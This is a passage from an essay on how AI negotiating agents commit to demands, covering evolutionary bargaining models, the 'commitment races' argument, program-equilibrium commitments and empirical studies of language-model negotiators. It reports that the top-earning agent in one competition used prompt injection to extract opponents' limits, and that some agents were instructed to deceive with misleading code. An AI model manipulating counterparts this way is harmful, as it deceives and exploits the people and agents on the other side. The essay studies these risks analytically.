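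*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system close to this design, in which a conventional program calculates every price and the language model only writes the messages. The program makes concessions, so it isn't obstinate, but a developer could use the same arrangement to demand a fixed share no matter how persuasive the other side was.

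The next condition is the cost of adaptive reasoning. A language model that generates long reasoning before each offer uses more computation than a fixed rule. If the extra reasoning costs five cents in a negotiation over 50 dollars, that is 0.001 of the pie. In the earlier calculation with hidden types, a cost of that size was enough to keep some obstinate types in the population, and lowering the cost hardly reduced the waste.

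This assumes that an agent gains almost nothing from being able to adapt, as in a long standoff between bargainers who all make the same demand. Adapting can gain it much more against varied opponents. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the best agent overall spent a long time analysing its position before it negotiated. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of the agents. The organisers did not deduct anything for computation, but in a large deal, a few cents would hardly have changed that ranking.

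### How fast success spreads

People copy each other's bargaining habits slowly and imperfectly, but a company can replace thousands of AI agents in a day, and an update to a widely used model can change every agent built on it. Such rapid changes resemble the simulations in which everyone copies the best performer at once. In those simulations, the equal split broke down more often but also returned sooner.

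Updates can also change behaviour that nobody was selecting for. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate in social dilemmas fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. Ellingsen's equal split is safe only against small groups of newcomers, and if most of the fair agents in a market ran on the same model, one update could remove the fair majority at once.

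The number of competitors also affects which agents selection favours. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had language models play a game in which a group must contribute enough to reach a shared target or risk losing what its members have kept. The study then calculated which model would spread if users copied the agents that earned more. When the population was a single group of players, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At moderate and high risk, it favoured a more cooperative model once the population reached seven or eight agents. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups picked by selection in the small population reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups picked at random. The winner also depended on how strong selection was and which models took part, so seven or eight agents is not a general threshold.

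The pattern matches Konrad and Morath's finding that people in small groups can get ahead by making their rivals worse off. If a few developers judge their agents against one another's, selection could favour agents that turn down profitable deals because a rival would gain more. A developer who looked only at an agent's own earnings would have no reason to keep one that did this.

### The race to commit

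Agents that can foresee the advantage of commitment can commit without being selected for it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems may want to commit themselves as early as possible, with disastrous results. The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how they came to face a choice. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat unless worried enough about its reputation.

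When two of these agents divide a pie, whoever commits first can get much more. "First" here means before learning too much, rather than earlier in time, because an agent that has learned or predicted the other's commitment will adapt to it. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before it has thought for long, although both would do better if they first learned more about the world and each other. In Ellingsen's terms, these agents are responsive to any commitment they know about, and each wants to become a greedy obstinate type before the other does.

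Commitments can conflict even when they aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they end up at war when they meet.

The earlier example with unequal risk aversion shows how small the disagreement can be. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Anna's side 0.38, and the Nash solution gives Ben's side 0.67. If each side's agent refuses to accept less than its share under the solution that favors it, their claims add up to about 1.05. The claims exceed the pie by only about a twentieth, but both sides get nothing, and each agent can say that it was only resisting unfair treatment.

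One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early leads them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight damaging battles, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could make an irrevocable commitment just by changing its code, and that others would find the commitment easier to believe. The system may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. A third objection is that an agent rash enough to fall for this reasoning would fall for other bad arguments too, and would be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it, and describes the essay's claims as "weakly held".

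The evolutionary models suggest a further reply, that selection can work against reckless commitment. Early commitment succeeds against opponents who give way, but reckless agents also meet each other and opponents who refuse. If agents bargain many times over small amounts, those that commit to excessive demands can become less common before they do much damage. The reply is much weaker in the case that worries Kokotajlo, where a few very powerful systems meet once and cannot undo the result, because selection can't correct a mistake that ends the process.

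Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, write that commitment can help agents cooperate when they don't trust each other, and that careful use of it generally strengthens the agent that commits. They also warn that incompatible commitments can lead to conflict, and that an agent may commit to generous terms that others exploit. Their example is Red Lobster, the restaurant chain whose "Endless Shrimp" deal some have blamed for its bankruptcy. An AI agent that always made the same modest demand would be open to the same exploitation by customers who adjusted to it.

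### Commitments that depend on the other program

Agents could avoid many collisions by making their commitments conditional on the other side's commitments. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how computer programs might do this in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two codes are identical and defects otherwise, neither player can gain by submitting something else. But as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, such programs are brittle because they require an exact match. Two programs that would behave identically might defect against each other because their spacing differs.

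This example, which is not from DiGiovanni and Clifton, shows how making a demand conditional can change the outcome of the demand game. A conditional program demands 0.7 from any program that would accept 0.3. It demands half from programs that insist on half, including copies of itself, and never accepts less than half. The table compares it with a fixed demand of 0.7 and with the fair and responsive types. Each entry is what the type on the left earns.

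| | Fair (0.5) | Fixed 0.7 | Responsive | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Responsive | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In a population with 60% fair and 40% responsive types, everyone earns 0.5. A newcomer with a fixed demand of 0.7 earns only 0.28, so it fails. A conditional newcomer earns 0.58 because it takes 0.7 from responsive types and still splits equally with fair ones. As conditional programs spread, responsive types earn less than the others and disappear. The remaining fair and conditional programs always split the pie equally with each other, and neither type yields to greedy demands.

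This outcome is more stable than the one in Ellingsen's model, where responsive types can multiply by drift until greedy types invade. Here a new responsive type earns less than the others whenever it meets a conditional program, because the program can read in its code that it will give way. Its owner would then have good reason to replace it.

To follow its rule, however, each program must predict what the other will do, which depends on what the first will do, and so on without end. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a solution by Caspar Oesterheld. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Each round of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so with ε = 1% two copies go through about 100 rounds on average and then cooperate. An opponent can take advantage of the unconditional cooperation,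 but not by much. For DiGiovanni and Clifton's more elaborate program, the most anyone can gain by submitting a different one is

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. With a pie of 1 and ε = 1%, this is about 0.02. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the simulations longer.

Their main contribution concerns private information. In their example, one country offers another a division of territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. A strong country could let inspectors in to prove its strength and get a better offer, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which its rival could then attack. So it keeps them out, rejects an offer meant for a weak country and goes to war.

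In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side's program can disclose information only to a program that is committed to using it as agreed. The strong country could then open its bases to a rival whose program ruled out an attack. In the demand game, an agent that knew the pie was small could prove it to a program committed to claiming half of the proven amount.

They prove that with such programs, rational players can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as if the others had done their best to punish her. In the demand game, the worst punishment is to claim the whole pie, which leaves the other player with nothing. The theorem therefore allows every division of the pie, as Nash's original game did. Conditional commitments can prevent waste but don't determine who gets what. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that agents will still need to coordinate when several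 outcomes are arguably fair, so conditional programs could also conflict if one uses the Nash solution and another the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

In practice, an agent also has to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it, and sharing that code may reveal private information the agent wanted to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only the results. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough, and call their framework an idealised standard.

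Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried a simpler version with language models. In each of ten stages, two agents based on Kimi K2 read the program the other had used in the previous stage, then wrote programs to play a social dilemma. Some agents had instructions to deceive their opponents, for instance by writing misleading code, but they did not earn substantially more than the agents they played. This is encouraging, but the agents read only a program from the previous stage, which their opponent was not bound to use again.

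### What firm and accommodating agents earn

Vaccaro and colleagues' competition offers the largest body of evidence on how well firmness works among AI agents. All the agents used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in their instructions. They held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

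Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less in each one. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warm agents still earned more overall because they made more deals. Dominant agents claimed more in each deal, but the two sides together gained less. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of dominance on how often agents reached agreement.

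That last result suggests that dominance in the competition was milder than obstinacy. An agent that never reduced a greedy demand would fail to reach a deal with any opponent that refused the demand. Assertive language and direct questions may have won better terms from opponents that were already inclined to agree. The comparison is also a correlation across instructions written by different people, and those who asked for warmth may have differed in other ways.

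The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a technique with no parallel in the evolutionary models. It inserted commands into its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they might offer, then pressed them whenever they offered less than that. The opposing agents rated their experience of it among the worst in the competition. Extracting an opponent's limits this way gives an agent the responsive type's knowledge without the opponent's consent.

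Affonso's experiment includes the demand game, played over repeated rounds with a pie of 100 tokens. Both players can see the full history of play. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% of the pie on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

Most of these agents are modest in the terminology of the bargaining models. Two agents that each demand 36% leave 28% of the pie unclaimed. If an agent always demanded 36%, a responsive opponent could take 64%, so selection should favour agents that claim what the others leave. However, averages don't show whether a model sticks to one demand or adjusts. The most advanced models also faced only simple scripted strategies and played each combination of game and opponent just once, so the figures for any one model are imprecise.

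Affonso measured how models react to their opponents in the social dilemmas. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated after either move, which is close to obstinacy. But these games can't show whether a flexible agent would give way to a greedy one. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector is both a punishment and the best reply. In the demand game, the best reply to a demand for 0.7 is to accept 0.3, so an agent can't punish the demand and also make its best reply. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma also didn't demand less in bargaining.

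*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which GPT-4 made significantly fewer successful deals when greedy or hostile agents took part. It also cites a supply-chain study in which language models were more inclined to agree than people, which made bargaining more efficient but less equal.

### Instructed and selected stubbornness

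In these bargaining experiments, agents were firm because of their instructions or because of how a developer had trained the underlying model. Their earnings show how much firmness gained against one particular set of opponents, but not whether firm agents would still earn as much after becoming common, which determines the outcome in models of selection.

A change in payoffs can even move AI agents' current behaviour in the opposite direction from selection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five language models with an evolutionary model of the prisoner's dilemma. As the payoffs grew, unconditional defection spread in the evolutionary model, while the language models taken together became more cooperative. The study stresses that the evolutionary model describes selection among rules, while the language models are fixed agents, so the contrast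 doesn't test either against the other.

Studies that apply selection to language-model agents have mostly used social dilemmas. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents into an evolving population. The agents differed in their goals, and none was defined by a fixed demand. Larger tournaments are also becoming more varied. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) brings rule-based, trained and language-model negotiators together in one market under a shared protocol, which no earlier study had done, according to its literature review.

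No published study appears to have put obstinate and responsive AI agents into one population in which the higher earners become more common. The competition format would need only a few changes to test this. Researchers could enter agents with fixed demands alongside agents that can see and respond to those demands, then replace the lowest earners with copies of the highest after each round. They could repeat the contest with hidden commitments, a pie of uncertain size or a charge for computation. Ellingsen's model predicts that with visible commitments and a known pie, greedy agents will spread if fewer than half of the others insist on an equal split.
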